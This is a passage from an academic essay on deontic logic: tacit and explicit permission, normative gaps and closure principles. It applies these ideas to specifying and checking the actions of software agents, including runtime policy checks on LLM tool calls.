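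The logic of Ju and Nygren also gives both plans the same status, but the opposite one. It permits a sequence if every way of carrying it out is legal, and forbids it if some way is illegal. Neither plan can be carried out, so both are permitted and neither is forbidden. The robot may therefore force the door and then use a card that it does not have, even if forcing the door by itself is forbidden.

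## Is an action permitted when the norms say nothing about it?

Photographing the doorway has exactly one possible result, a state w5 in which the robot has taken the picture. No norm covers the action because the building's rules apply only to entry, but the managers could issue one at any time.

A model can represent this silence with two relations between states. L contains the transitions that some norm permits, and U contains those that some norm forbids. The step from w0 to w5 is in neither. A ruling on photographs would add that step to L or U but would not change the gaps at the card reader and the handle.

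### Norms and statements about norms

"You may park here" can grant a permission, as when a landowner says it to a driver, or report one, as when a passer-by says it after reading the signs. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin based their account of legal gaps on this ambiguity. They call the landowner's utterance a norm and the passer-by's a norm-proposition, which is true or false depending on what some authority has laid down. Åqvist (2008) explains in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions* that they held that norms and norm-propositions have different logical properties and need separate study.

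Åqvist's version of their logic starts from standard deontic logic, where "forbidden" just means "not permitted", and adds two operators for an authority, here the managers. Nφ means that φ follows from what the managers have ruled, and Mφ means that φ is compatible with it, so Mφ is short for ¬N¬φ. If p is "the robot photographs the doorway", there are three possible reports:

- the managers forbid p: N¬Pp
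- the managers explicitly permit p: NPp
- the managers tacitly permit p: MPp, which is short for ¬N¬Pp

Tacit permission is therefore only the absence of a prohibition. Explicit permission requires a ruling, and the managers have made none about photographs, so both NPp and N¬Pp are false. The underlying logic is still closed, since Pp ∨ ¬Pp is a theorem and the managers are committed to it. They are like someone who believes a tossed coin landed heads or tails but has no belief about which.

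This kind of gap is compatible with closure for the norms themselves. The gaps in DL+ are different because Pα and Fα are both false there without any mention of an authority.

In *La clausura interna de los sistemas normativos*, Spector (2013) takes two readings of the closure principle from Alchourrón and Bulygin's book *Normative Systems*. If "permitted" means tacitly permitted, the principle means "if the system does not forbid an action, the system does not forbid it", which is true of every system but uninformative. If "permitted" means explicitly permitted, the principle means that a permission follows from the system wherever a prohibition does not, which is true of some systems but not others.

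### A truth of logic or one more norm?

Alchourrón and Bulygin argued against legal theorists, such as Carlos Cossio, who held that every legal system is necessarily complete. They call it a trick to rule out gaps by defining a gap as an action that is neither forbidden nor tacitly permitted. In their view, an authority can fill gaps with a closure rule, a further norm that permits whatever its other norms do not forbid. The principle that there is no crime without a law is an example. A legal system may or may not contain such a rule.

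Bulygin later made the same charge against Joseph Raz. For Raz, legal statements are about reasons for action, and a person has a conclusive legal permission to do something exactly when the law gives no conclusive reason against doing it. Bulygin objected that only a norm can authorise conduct and that Raz's rule is an empty truth about norms. Spector defends Raz by reading the rule as a theorem about practical reasons, valid for anyone who reasons from within the system, rather than as a description of the system from outside.

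Spector is probably right about what Raz meant, but that does not make the theorem a substitute for a closure norm. According to Barbosa and Schang's *Legal Gaps and their Logical Forms* (2024), Raz holds that an explicit permission always has a source, such as a statute, whereas the mere absence of a legal reason has none. Both sides can therefore agree that nothing in the building's rules deals with photographs, but they disagree about whether to call taking them "permitted".

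Citizens may do anything that no norm forbids, while public bodies may do only what a norm authorises. This contrast favours Alchourrón and Bulygin on the point that matters in practice. Raz's theorem holds in both cases, because a general ban on unauthorised acts gives the public body a conclusive reason to refrain. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a citizen may act without authorisation and a public body may not. The explanation has to be a norm that applies to only one of them.

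Writing Pₑ and Fₑ for explicit permission and explicit prohibition makes the two norms easy to tell apart:

- for citizens, ¬Fₑα → Pα
- for public bodies, ¬Pₑα → Fα

The corresponding maxims are equivalent in standard deontic logic, so Jan Woleński looked beyond that logic for a way to separate them. Barbosa and Schang go further and build a many-valued system to do so. But classical logic is enough if the conditions are about which norms the authority has issued, because the two rules then disagree about an action on which it has issued no norm.

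Barbosa and Schang label the first rule "Common Law" and the second "Civil Law", following Woleński's "British" and "German" legalism. The labels are misleading, since continental criminal law also has the principle of no punishment without law.

Woleński's treatment of public bodies suggests why they need more than the absence of a ban for an action to be permitted. In his example, a committee has the power to dissolve itself before its term ends, and if it does, everyone must respect the decision. He analyses this sort of permission by the obligations that arise when somebody uses it. The absence of a ban on dissolving the committee could hardly create those obligations. A citizen who whistles in the street imposes no such obligations, so the absence of a ban is enough to permit the whistling.

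### Does an explicit permission do anything?

One might reply that explicitly permitting an action only informs people that it is not forbidden, which was already true if no norm forbade it. Alf Ross argued against the idea of a permissive norm. Monti (2013), in *Sin permiso*, reviews Alchourrón and Bulygin's answers to Ross, finds them unsatisfactory, and concludes that without better reasons we should abandon the distinction between the two kinds of permission.

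Adding a closure norm that explicitly permits everything unregulated is not always harmless, because other norms can depend on whether a permission is tacit or explicit. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, give an example with three rules about Italian income tax. Anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year owes tax there on worldwide income. Citizens of countries with a tax treaty are exempt if they keep their fiscal residence at home. Anyone who is exempt for some other reason, and chooses not to pay in Italy, must declare where he does pay. A treaty citizen who stays all year and a visitor who stays for three months both owe nothing, but only the visitor has to make the declaration, because his permission not to pay is tacit while the treaty citizen's is explicit. The closure norm would blur this difference by making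 both permissions explicit.

An explicit permission can also bind the authority that grants it. Hans Kelsen distinguished conduct that the law positively permits from conduct that it merely doesn't forbid, which he called permitted "only in a negative sense". Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor extend his theory in *Permission in a Kelsenian Perspective* by attaching an official approval to some kinds of conduct and a disapproval to others. Approval commits the authority not to punish that conduct. In their example of a park, walking on the lawn has an approval and walking on the flower beds has a disapproval. Flying a kite there has neither, so someone who does it has no such commitment to rely on.

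### Two norms and a fire alarm

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre's input/output logic computes both kinds of permission from a list of norms. Each norm is a pair (a, x) of sentences, a condition and a conclusion, and the norm itself is not treated as true or false. The logic works out which conclusions the facts trigger. An obligating norm (a, x) means that if a is the case, x ought to be. A permissive norm has the same form but is kept on a separate list.

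Olszewski, Parent and Van der Torre, in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, define the two kinds of permission for a whole family of these logics. Given the facts:

- x is tacitly permitted if not-x does not follow from the obligating norms.
- x is explicitly permitted if x follows from the obligating norms together with at most one permissive norm.

Because of the limit of one, permission to do each of two actions does not imply permission to do both. Alice may be allowed to drink and allowed to drive without being allowed to do both.

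Suppose the building has only two norms. The obligating norm (⊤, ¬open) forbids the robot to open the door. Its condition, ⊤, always holds, so its output is ¬open whatever the facts are. The permissive norm (alarm, open) allows the robot to open the door if the fire alarm is ringing, and adds the output "open" only then.

| Situation | What the robot does | Tacitly permitted? | Explicitly permitted? |
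|---|---|---|---|
| no alarm | opens the door | no | no |
| no alarm | leaves it shut | yes | yes |
| no alarm | photographs the doorway | yes | no |
| alarm | opens the door | no | yes |

Leaving the door shut is explicitly permitted because it is obligatory, and under the definition the norms that require an action are enough to make it explicitly permitted. Photographing is the example of an action that no norm covers.

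In the last row, opening the door during a fire is explicitly permitted but not tacitly permitted, because the ban still follows from the obligating norm. Makinson and van der Torre proved for their original logics that explicit permission implies tacit permission, setting aside contradictory facts, exactly when the two lists are cross-coherent. Lists are cross-coherent when no consistent set of facts makes something obligatory and its opposite explicitly permitted, a condition the fire rule violates.

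It also causes trouble in the simplest of those logics, which adds everything that follows logically from the triggered conclusions. During a fire, the two norms together give "open" and "not open". Anything follows from a contradiction, so photographing the doorway also becomes explicitly permitted. Olszewski and colleagues favour logics with a consistency check, which combine norms only if their conditions and conclusions can all be true together. Under such a check, the fire rule permits opening the door and has no bearing on photographs.

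The fire rule is plainly meant as an exception, and Olszewski and colleagues propose a definition that treats it as one. Something is obligatory with exceptions if it follows from the obligating norms and its opposite is not explicitly permitted. In their example, a permissive norm lifts a parking ban at weekends. In the same way, the ban on opening the door lapses during a fire. They point out that tacit permission could not create such exceptions, because an action is tacitly permitted exactly when no ban on it is in force. Ross's supporters could get the same result by rewriting the two norms as a single ban on opening the door when there is no fire, but someone would have to revise the original ban for each new exception.

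### When norms conflict

In the fire alarm example, it is clear which norm should prevail. Governatori and Mullins consider a case where one norm requires a, another requires not-a, and nothing determines which prevails. A cautious reasoner derives neither obligation. Whether a is permitted may still matter, since a third norm may attach a consequence to its being permitted. They describe three options: both a and not-a are permitted, neither is, or there is a gap. They choose the first, arguing that a legal system has principles for resolving conflicts and that a judge has to decide whether the consequence applies.

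A judge has a duty to decide, so the case can't stay open forever. But the judge could equally well settle it by ranking the norms, so the duty doesn't show that "both permitted" is the right decision.

Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, uses the case of the rescue vessel Sea Watch 3 to show why the question matters. In 2019, maritime law required the ship to help boats in distress nearby, while an Italian decree banned it from rescuing migrants in waters off Italy. According to Governatori, under maritime law a vessel that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear. Staying in the area is therefore a breach if the conflict permits the ship not to assist, but not otherwise. An Italian court held that maritime law prevailed.

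Governatori also proves that several standard methods of computer reasoning cannot derive tacit permission from such a conflict, even with the rule "x is tacitly permitted if there is no derivation of a duty to do the opposite". One of these methods looks for stable models, meaning sets of conclusions that support themselves. The conflict has one stable model in which the ship must assist and assisting is tacitly permitted, and another in which it must not assist and not assisting is tacitly permitted. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both models contain, so it derives no tacit permission.

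"Tacitly permitted" therefore has at least two meanings when norms conflict. Under the definition of Olszewski and colleagues, each norm still creates its own obligation, so neither assisting nor refraining is tacitly permitted. Under that of Governatori and Mullins, the obligations cancel out, so both assisting and refraining are tacitly permitted. The two definitions give the same result for the photograph, where no norms apply.

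### The other closure question

The "closure" in Governatori and Mullins's title is closure under logical consequence, not the closure principle. The issue is whether b is obligatory when a is obligatory and a implies b. Their example, from a debate between Lou Goble and John Broome, is a law that bans camping on public streets at any time. Goble thinks a camper would have a poor defence if he pleaded that the law never mentioned Thursday night. Broome replies that the camper has broken the ban on camping at any time, and that there is no separate ban on camping on Thursdays.

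Governatori and Mullins agree with Broome, because strict closure under consequence would ban camping on Tuesdays even if another norm permitted it. They suggest instead that what follows from an obligation is normally obligatory too, unless a stronger or more specific norm defeats it.

The two closure questions affect each other, however. If the general ban doesn't extend to Thursday, camping on Thursday is not forbidden under that description, so it is tacitly permitted. Something similar happens in the building example if the logic has a consistency check but doesn't add logical consequences. "Not open" is then an output but the weaker "not both open and photograph" is not, so opening the door while photographing it is tacitly permitted, even though opening it is not. Anyone who wants to treat unregulated actions as permitted should first make sure that bans extend to specific cases, at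 least by a rule of thumb like the one above. Otherwise many actions will seem unregulated only because the logic doesn't extend the bans to them.

### Allow, refuse or refer

An authority that has issued no norm about an action can still have a rule for such cases. In a model with L and U, it can allow every transition outside U, refuse every transition outside L, or refer each transition in neither to someone who can decide.

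The rule to allow whatever the norms do not prohibit is usually applied in criminal law. According to Tikhonravov's *Nulla Poena Sine Lege in Continental Criminal Law*, defenders of "no punishment without law" value it because it protects the freedom to do whatever the law does not prohibit. Critics reply that it stops courts from deterring harmful acts in time when the legislature has failed to foresee them. How serious this problem is depends on how well the legislature anticipates harm.

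Refusing every action that the norms don't list as permitted works only if the list is complete, and it seldom is. Barbosa and Schang imagine a lift with a sign that permits smoking and nothing else. If everything unlisted is forbidden, whistling is forbidden too. The problem is worse when the list also leaves out omissions. If the managers have listed neither photographing nor refraining from it, refusing both leaves the robot with no lawful option. In the action system, if no norm permits waiting or any other step from w0, then R(w0) is empty and DL+ forbids everything the robot can do. A workable rule of refusal therefore has to exempt inaction, or at least some safe form of it.

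Legal philosophers disagree about what judges do when the law doesn't settle a case. As Navarro notes, Bulygin holds that judges have discretion when there is a gap. H. L. A. Hart also accepted that judges have to make some law in hard cases, though within tighter limits than a legislature. Norberto Bobbio worried that such lawmaking violates the separation of powers. Verenich (2017) reports in *The Gaps in Legal Systems* that Ronald Dworkin denied that judges need to make law, since legal principles supply one right answer even where the rules don't. If Dworkin is right, the judge discovers a status the action already had, whereas for the others its status was unsettled until the judge decided.

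In either case the agent needs to know what to do before the answer arrives. The managers could tell the robot not to take photographs until they reply, which is in effect a temporary refusal. A court normally hears the case after the act, when the agent can no longer wait for a ruling, and the principle of "no punishment without law" is meant to prevent a judge from punishing someone under a rule the judge has just made. Referral therefore always has to be combined with one of the other two rules, at least until the answer arrives.

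All three rules also help only once someone has decided that the norms do not cover an action, and this can be unclear. Bobbio's example is a lift with a no-smoking sign. A passenger who whistles is clearly outside the ban, and one who smokes a pipe is close enough to fall under it by analogy. For Bobbio, the real gaps are the borderline cases, where it is unclear whether to extend the ban or to treat the conduct as free.

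None of the three rules should apply to actions with no possible effect. If they are rules about transitions, they cannot apply, because using the missing card involves no transition from w0. Changing L, U or R therefore leaves that action neither permitted nor forbidden in DL+. If the rules applied to whole actions instead, any action without a status would get one. Refusing would then turn DL+ back into DL, and allowing would permit the robot to use the resident's card until it found the card. Referring would send the managers questions about cards the robot does not have, and no answer could make using them possible.

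An action can lack both a norm and a result, as taking a photograph does when the robot's camera has a flat battery. The managers may still want to decide in advance whether to permit photographs, but their decision would concern the state in which the battery is charged. In that state the transition exists, and any of the three rules can apply to it.

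## How could such a logic state constraints on an artificial agent?

The delivery robot has so few actions and states that a reader can check every verdict by eye. A software agent that works on files needs a specification that lets a program compute the verdict before each action. The clauses of DL+ are enough to write a small specification of this kind.

### A specification for a file agent

Suppose an agent can read, edit and delete files in an office folder. The folder can hold a draft report, a payroll list and some notes. The office's only rule is that the agent must not change or delete the payroll list.

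A state records, for each file, whether it is in its original form, edited or missing, and whether the agent has read it. This gives six conditions per file and 216 states in all. In the starting state, s0, the draft and the payroll list are in their original form, the notes are missing, and the agent has read nothing.

The states have to record whether the agent has read the payroll list. Otherwise reading it would lead back to the same state, as waiting does, and R could not forbid reading the list while allowing the agent to wait.

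The agent has eleven actions. It can wait, and it can read, edit or delete any of the three files. It can also run a clean-up tool that deletes whichever file has gone unopened for longest.

A short rule can generate the state pairs of each action. For example, "Delete the notes" pairs each of the 144 states in which the notes exist with the state that differs only in that the notes are missing. No pair begins in the other 72 states. The clean-up tool has two possible results in s0, one without the draft and one without the payroll list, because the states do not record when anyone last opened a file.

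A rule can also define R. A transition is lawful if some action can bring it about and it leaves the payroll list in the same form. The first condition matters only for obligation, because if R contained transitions that no action can bring about, no action could cover every lawful transition. By counting every transition that meets both conditions as lawful, the modeller has already chosen to allow whatever the office has not forbidden.

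Before each action, the program takes the present state u and the requested action A and does the following:

1. Find A(u). If it is empty, return "no possible effect".
2. Otherwise, compare A(u) with R(u). If they have no state in common, return "forbidden".
3. Otherwise, return "permitted".

Swapping the first two steps would give the verdicts of DL.

| Request in s0 | Possible results | Verdict |
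|---|---|---|
| wait | nothing changes | permitted |
| edit the draft | the draft is in its edited form | permitted |
| delete the payroll list | the payroll list is missing | forbidden |
| run the clean-up tool | the draft or the payroll list is missing | permitted |
| delete the notes | none | no possible effect |

The office would probably object to the fourth row, since the tool may delete the payroll list. The office could add a verdict for mixed actions, which the program would return if some but not all of A(u) lies in R(u). DL+ has no formula for this verdict, but the program already has the information to compute it.

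A less obvious flaw in the specification is that, after one violation, the agent could go on changing salaries with permission. Once the agent has edited the payroll list in breach of the rule, a second edit leaves the list in its edited form and so leads back to the same state. Waiting in that state is the same transition and is lawful, so the second edit is lawful too. To prevent this, the modeller can add a bit to each state that flips whenever the agent edits the list, and require lawful transitions to leave the bit unchanged.

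### What to do about a file that is not there

If a user asks the agent to delete the notes after somebody has already removed them, DL would class the request as forbidden, like an attempt to delete the payroll list. It treats the missing card and the stolen one alike in the same way. An administrator who suspends agents after a certain number of forbidden requests would therefore count both requests.

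The separate verdict distinguishes a planning error from an attempted violation. In the first case the agent is working from an outdated list of files and should fetch a new one. In the second it should drop the plan or ask for an exception.

The drawback is that the specification must now state what the agent does next. Skipping the step seems harmless here, because the notes the user wanted gone are already gone. But suppose the user asks the agent to add the text of the draft to the notes and then delete the draft. The first step has no possible effect, because there are no notes to edit. If the agent skips it and continues, it deletes the only copy of the text without taking an unlawful step.

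A safer rule would require the agent to stop the plan at the first step that can have no effect and report that step to the user. The rule should also limit repeated requests. Otherwise the agent could request the same deletion forever with no violation in its log.

The extra verdict can also leak information. An agent that is not supposed to know which files a folder contains could request deletions and see which ones return "forbidden" and which return "no possible effect". Web servers can similarly reveal whether a file exists by using separate codes for "forbidden" and "not found". The HTTP standard lets a server answer "not found" in both cases to hide that a file exists.

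Redescribing the action can remove the gap, as with the key card. The Unix command rm normally reports an error if the file is missing, but with the option -f it does nothing and reports success. If deletion means "make sure the file is gone", the modeller should include the pair (s0, s0), and DL+ then permits the request.

### Other formalisms for agents

Formalisms for programming agents usually give each action a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform the action. The precondition for deleting the notes is that they exist. The formalisms differ in what follows when a precondition fails.

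In agent programs, which Eiter, Subrahmanian and Pick introduced in 1999, a developer writes rules that make actions permitted, forbidden, obligatory or done, or that waive an obligation. *Probabilistic Agent Programs* (Dix, Nanni and Subrahmanian, 2008) restates the conditions these statuses must meet. No action is both permitted and forbidden, and an action is permitted only if its precondition holds. The agent does every obligatory action and only permitted ones.

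These conditions do not require every action to be either permitted or forbidden. Deleting the missing notes is not permitted, and it is forbidden only if a rule forbids it. An action that no rule mentions can also be neither permitted nor forbidden. In both cases the agent does not perform the action. Unlike the F of DL+, a prohibition here can apply to an action that is not possible, so a developer can forbid deleting a file before anyone has created it.

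A developer who wants closure can add the rule "α is permitted if it is not forbidden", but a rule that grants permission applies only when the action's precondition holds. The closure rule therefore permits deleting the draft if nothing forbids it, but deleting the missing notes, which can have no effect, remains neither permitted nor forbidden.

Dix and colleagues extend the system to agents that are unsure whether a precondition holds. In their example, image software has identified a vehicle as either a T-72 or a T-80 tank, and the agent considers erasing the T-80 from the results. The T-80 is there with probability 0.3, and the action changes nothing in the states without it. One version of their semantics permits an action only if its precondition is certain. Another requires the precondition to have a probability of at least p, a threshold the developer chooses.

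Lowering the probability threshold p can create duties as well as permissions. Dix and colleagues give a program in which an agent must act if a precondition holds, and the precondition has probability 0.7. If p is 0.8, the duty does not apply and the agent may do nothing. If p is 0.6, it applies and the agent must act. The same would be true of a file agent required to delete notes that probably exist.

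Marek Sergot and Robert Craven's coloured transition systems mark both states and transitions. When constructing a system in their action language nC+, the modeller specifies which states and transitions are obligatory or prohibited. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* instead starts from an uncoloured system and colours it with norms written in a modal language, much as the rule about the payroll list is used to generate R. The same language can also define how norms on states affect norms on transitions, for example by making every step from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one unacceptable.

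Deleting the missing notes has no transitions to colour, so the colours of transitions cannot determine whether the action is prohibited. As with DL and DL+, that depends on whether a prohibited action must have at least one transition.

In the situation calculus, a situation is a history, the sequence of actions performed so far. Different actions therefore lead to different situations, and a second edit of the payroll list never restores an earlier situation. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, add norms of the form "if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ". For simplicity, they leave out preconditions. Deleting the missing notes then leads to a new situation in which the notes are still missing, so the lack of a result cannot leave this action neither permitted nor forbidden.

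The norms rank each single action, with 0 as the best, rather than sorting actions into permitted and forbidden ones. Suppose the agent ought not to edit the payroll list, but ought to keep a copy if it does. These norms have the same form as those in Claßen and Delgrande's example of a murderer who should at least murder gently. Not editing has rank 0, editing with a copy has rank 1, and editing without one has rank 2. A planner then searches for the course of action with the lowest total rank.

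A program, meaning a complex action, is permitted if the ranking places every way of carrying it out among the best available. A program that can be carried out in both good and bad ways is therefore not permitted, and one that nobody can carry out is trivially permitted, as in Segerberg's logic.

The ranks are useful once an agent is going to break a rule anyway, because DL+ forbids both kinds of edit and gives no reason to prefer the one with a copy. But adding the ranks together treats them as amounts. It gives two edits with a copy the same total as one without, and nothing in the norms justifies that.

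Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge another problem with exceptions. In their example, one norm forbids eating with one's hands, and a more specific norm requires eating pizza that way. The resulting ranking makes eating pizza worse than not eating it, even for someone who eats it with their hands. They attribute this to the method they borrow for ranking conditional rules, which was designed for reasoning about what is normal.

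**Ensuring and admitting.** The clean-up tool raises the question of whether an action must guarantee a result or only make it possible. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi 2024) distinguishes the two. An action ensures a result if the result follows whatever other agents do, and admits it if the result may follow. The paper's example is a regulation that lets a factory dump any amount of a pollutant in a river as long as the fish survive. More than 100 grams a day kills them, and a factory upstream may dump up to 60. Dumping up to 40 grams ensures that the fish survive and dumping up to 100 admits it, so the factory's limit could be either figure, depending on which the regulation requires.

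"The agent may do anything as long as the payroll list stays intact" is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may run the clean-up tool if every action that admits this result is permitted, but not if only actions that ensure it are permitted. Shi also defines two weaker permissions. One requires only that some permitted action ensures the result, and the other only that some permitted action admits it. With a single agent and one outcome per action, ensuring and admitting are equivalent. In general, none of the four permissions can be defined in terms of the others.

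Each available action in Shi's models either belongs to the set of permitted actions or does not, so gaps cannot arise for these actions. Deleting the missing notes is not an available action, because every combination of available actions must lead to at least one next state. The set of permitted actions is never empty, which also excludes cases like the robot on the ramp, whose only option is unlawful.

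*From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators*, by Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, considers agents that may act only with permission. A designer lists explicit allowances, and one state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every allowance the other satisfies. Something is implicitly permitted under a condition if it is true in at least one of the best states that meet the condition. It is prohibited if the premises imply that its opposite is permitted but do not imply that it is itself permitted. Anything not prohibited is tacitly permitted, but an agent should not act on tacit permission alone.

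In one case study, two rules allow a robot to cross a junction. The first applies when the light is green, and the second when the light is green or flashing orange and no vehicle is coming from the right. Under the logic, the robot may cross on green but not on red, and it may cross on flashing orange only if it also knows that the way is clear.

Yet crossing on red is not prohibited under their definition. It would be prohibited only if the premises implied that the robot may stay where it is on red, and the designer has listed no such permission. Since crossing on red is neither implicitly permitted nor prohibited, it is tacitly permitted. Only the requirement of an explicit or implicit permission keeps the robot from crossing.

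The result is different for deleting the missing notes. If the premises state that the deletion is impossible, the agent does not delete the notes in any state, including the best ones. Not deleting them is therefore implicitly permitted and deleting them is not, so the deletion is prohibited even if the designer has explicitly allowed it. DL+ would give the opposite results if the modeller marked crossing on red as unlawful. The robot would be forbidden to cross, and deleting the notes would be neither permitted nor forbidden.

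Checking whether a formula is valid in this logic is PSPACE-complete when the list of allowances is the same in every state. Ciabattoni and colleagues translate the problem into one that existing solvers can handle, though solving it can still take very long in the worst case. But computing a verdict for the file agent only requires comparing two sets of states.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) presents Deontic Action Model Logic, which so far covers obligations but not permissions or prohibitions, so it has no closure principle to accept or reject. In this logic, an action is obligatory if its precondition holds and no alternative has a higher expected value. In a well-known puzzle, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and the rescuers do not know which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither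 saves nine. If both shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

The file agent could use the same calculation for the clean-up tool. If deleting the draft is worth 10, deleting the payroll list 0 and waiting 9, the agent ought to wait. Unlike DL+, this calculation accounts for how bad each result is, but somebody has to supply the values, and the logic still treats all possibilities as equally likely. The logic also assumes that no action at a decision point leads to an empty model, so the agent has to remove impossible actions, such as deleting the missing notes, before it compares its options.

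One of Cignarale's axioms needs correcting before a program could rely on it. With pre(α) for the precondition of α, and leaving out the symbols for agents and models, it is:

O(α | ¬φ) ↔ pre(α) ∧ ¬O(α | φ)

Blocking the first shaft is possible but not obligatory. If φ is always true, the axiom's right-hand side holds, so the axiom makes blocking the shaft obligatory under a condition that can never be met. The logic's truth conditions exclude this. The axiom becomes correct if its right-hand side also requires α to have the highest expected value.

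| Formalism | Deleting the missing notes | An action that no norm mentions |
|---|---|---|
| DL+ | neither permitted nor forbidden | the modeller must still mark its transitions |
| Dix and colleagues | not permitted, and forbidden only if a rule forbids it | neither, so the agent does not do it |
| coloured transition systems | depends on the definition of a prohibited action | depends on how the norms colour its transitions |
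| Claßen and Delgrande | leads to a new situation, which has a rank | has the best rank |
| Shi | not an available action | the modeller must still classify it |
| Ciabattoni and colleagues | prohibited, if the premises state that it is impossible | may be neither, so the agent does not do it |
| Cignarale | must be left out of the options | has no permission or prohibition |

### Checking a tool call before it runs

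An agent built on a large language model acts by calling tools, such as a function that deletes a file. Putting rules in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system, AgenticRei, that checks each call outside the model. AgenticRei uses Rei, a policy language based on deontic logic. It intercepts the call, reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, and looks for rules that apply. The verdict is PERMIT, PROHIBIT or DEFAULT-DENY, and only PERMIT lets the call go ahead.

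Joshi and colleagues illustrate the system with five policies. The simplest lets all agents read public documents and forbids them to delete user records. A second permits software installation but obliges the agent to notify the chief information security officer. A third bans exports of regulated data unless the agent has a credential from a named authority, and an explicit priority rule gives this exception precedence over the ban. The fourth bans reading health information and automatically covers new kinds of health record. The last combines several of these features in rules for large payments.

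Joshi and colleagues report only speed measurements. On one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, and the query itself took less than one. They call these figures preliminary. Their prototype only simulates the cryptographic check of credentials, and they are still connecting it to production software for agents. The five policies are good evidence of what Rei can express, but not of how often the system would stop a real agent from causing harm.

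AgenticRei implements Rei, not DL+, and its DEFAULT-DENY result does not mean that an action has "no possible effect". The system returns DEFAULT-DENY when it finds no rule, or after a timeout or a software error, so the result depends on the policy and the checking process. Knowing the subject, action and resource is also not enough to determine what effects the action can have.

If a policy permits the agent to delete notes, a request to delete notes that do not exist can receive PERMIT, and the file system then reports the error. If no rule covers notes, the request receives DEFAULT-DENY, and the agent gets a policy-violation message for an attempt that could not have changed anything.

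Permitting an impossible action can also create a false obligation. When a permission carries an obligation, AgenticRei registers the obligation before it returns the result of the action. If a software installation fails, the agent may still have to notify the security officer of the installation, unless something cancels the obligation. Checking that the action has a possible result before the permission takes effect would prevent this, at least when the failure is predictable.

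The policies also deny any action that isn't explicitly permitted, which makes some prohibitions redundant for the agent's behaviour. The first policy permits no deletions, so a request to delete a user record would fail even without the ban. The ban changes the verdict from DEFAULT-DENY to PROHIBIT, which is useful to an auditor. It affects what the agent can do only if someone later adds a broader permission to delete.

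Other policy languages classify refusals differently. XACML, an older standard for access control, has the verdict NotApplicable for requests that no policy matches and a separate verdict, Indeterminate, for errors. The software that enforces the policy can then decide how to treat each one, including whether to allow, refuse or refer a request that no policy matches. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, settles this in advance by returning only "allow" or "deny" and denying whatever no policy permits. NotApplicable does not mean that the action is impossible, because a policy can match a request to delete a file whether or not the file exists.

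Joshi and colleagues argue that Rei goes beyond these languages mainly in how it treats obligations, classes of resource and conflicts between rules. They support this with worked examples but do not test the other systems on the same policies. None of the advantages they list concerns actions without results, so a designer who wants a verdict on such actions would have to add a model of effects to any of these languages.

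One could then run both checks on every request and log both results. If the norms prohibit the request, the agent would receive only that result. A request to delete a protected file that does not exist would return "prohibited", while the log would also record that the request had no possible effect. The agent would not learn whether the file exists, and the administrator would see that the agent had tried to delete something protected. Unlike F in DL+, this prohibition depends on the rule and not on what the agent can do at the moment. For the missing notes, which no rule protects, the agent would still receive "no possible effect" and could fetch a new list of files.

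## Where does the logic part from the behaviour of real systems?

The conclusion that an action has "no possible effect" is correct only if the modeller has listed every result the action can have. If the list is incomplete, DL+ is more vulnerable to error than DL, as an ordinary failed login shows.

### A login that fails

Suppose the office's file agent also fetches figures from an accounts system, where it logs in under an employee's name, but the employee has changed her password and the agent has only the old one. In the model, "log in" always ends with the agent logged in, so the action has no possible result when the password is wrong. The real system writes a log entry after each failed login and locks the account after three in a row. The office allows the log entries but forbids the agent to lock an employee out.

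| Failed logins so far | Results in the model | DL | DL+ | Actual result | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | forbidden | neither | a first log entry | permitted |
| 1 | none | forbidden | neither | a second log entry | permitted |
| 2 | none | forbidden | neither | a third log entry and a locked account | forbidden |

The correct verdict is the same for both logics, because the action really has a result in every row. Both logics are wrong in the first two rows, though the agent loses only a harmless attempt. In the last row, DL gives the right verdict for a bad reason, while DL+ misses a real prohibition. Checking the request separately against the office's rules would not help, because no rule mentions logins. The office has banned an effect, so the program needs information about which actions cause it.

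Suppose a modeller leaves out some of an action's results. Let A(u) be the actual results and A′(u) the results in the model, so that A′(u) ⊆ A(u). If the action is really forbidden, A(u) contains no lawful state, and so neither does A′(u). DL therefore still forbids the action, however many results are missing. DL+ does too, unless all the results are missing, in which case it neither forbids nor permits the action. Omissions cannot create a false permission in either logic, because any lawful result in the model is also an actual result.

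The harm from the error depends on how the program treats a request in the gap. If it stops and reports the request to the user, the account stays open. But a designer could easily decide to let such requests through, reasoning that an action without effects can't do any damage, and then the third attempt locks the account. With DL, the program would have refused the first attempt.

DL gives little protection, however, because the modeller could just as well have described a failed login as leading back to the same state, as waiting does. Staying in that state is lawful, so both logics would then permit all three attempts. DL is safer when a modeller leaves out an action's results, but not when he wrongly describes the action as changing nothing.

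One repair is to give every unchecked action a placeholder result, "something unknown", which lies outside R(u). The unchecked login then has one result, an unlawful one, and DL+ forbids it. The modeller may remove the placeholder only with evidence that the action has no effect in that state. DL+ then gives the same verdict as DL on unchecked actions and differs from it only where somebody has established that the action has no effect. The placeholder makes no difference to an action that also has a lawful result, since one lawful result is enough for permission. To catch unknown effects of such an action, the program needs the separate verdict for mixed actions.

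### Traces

It also helps to model what the agent controls. The agent submits a password, and the server determines whether the login succeeds. If we treat the attempt as a separate action, as with the thief and the empty pocket, it has results even when the login fails.

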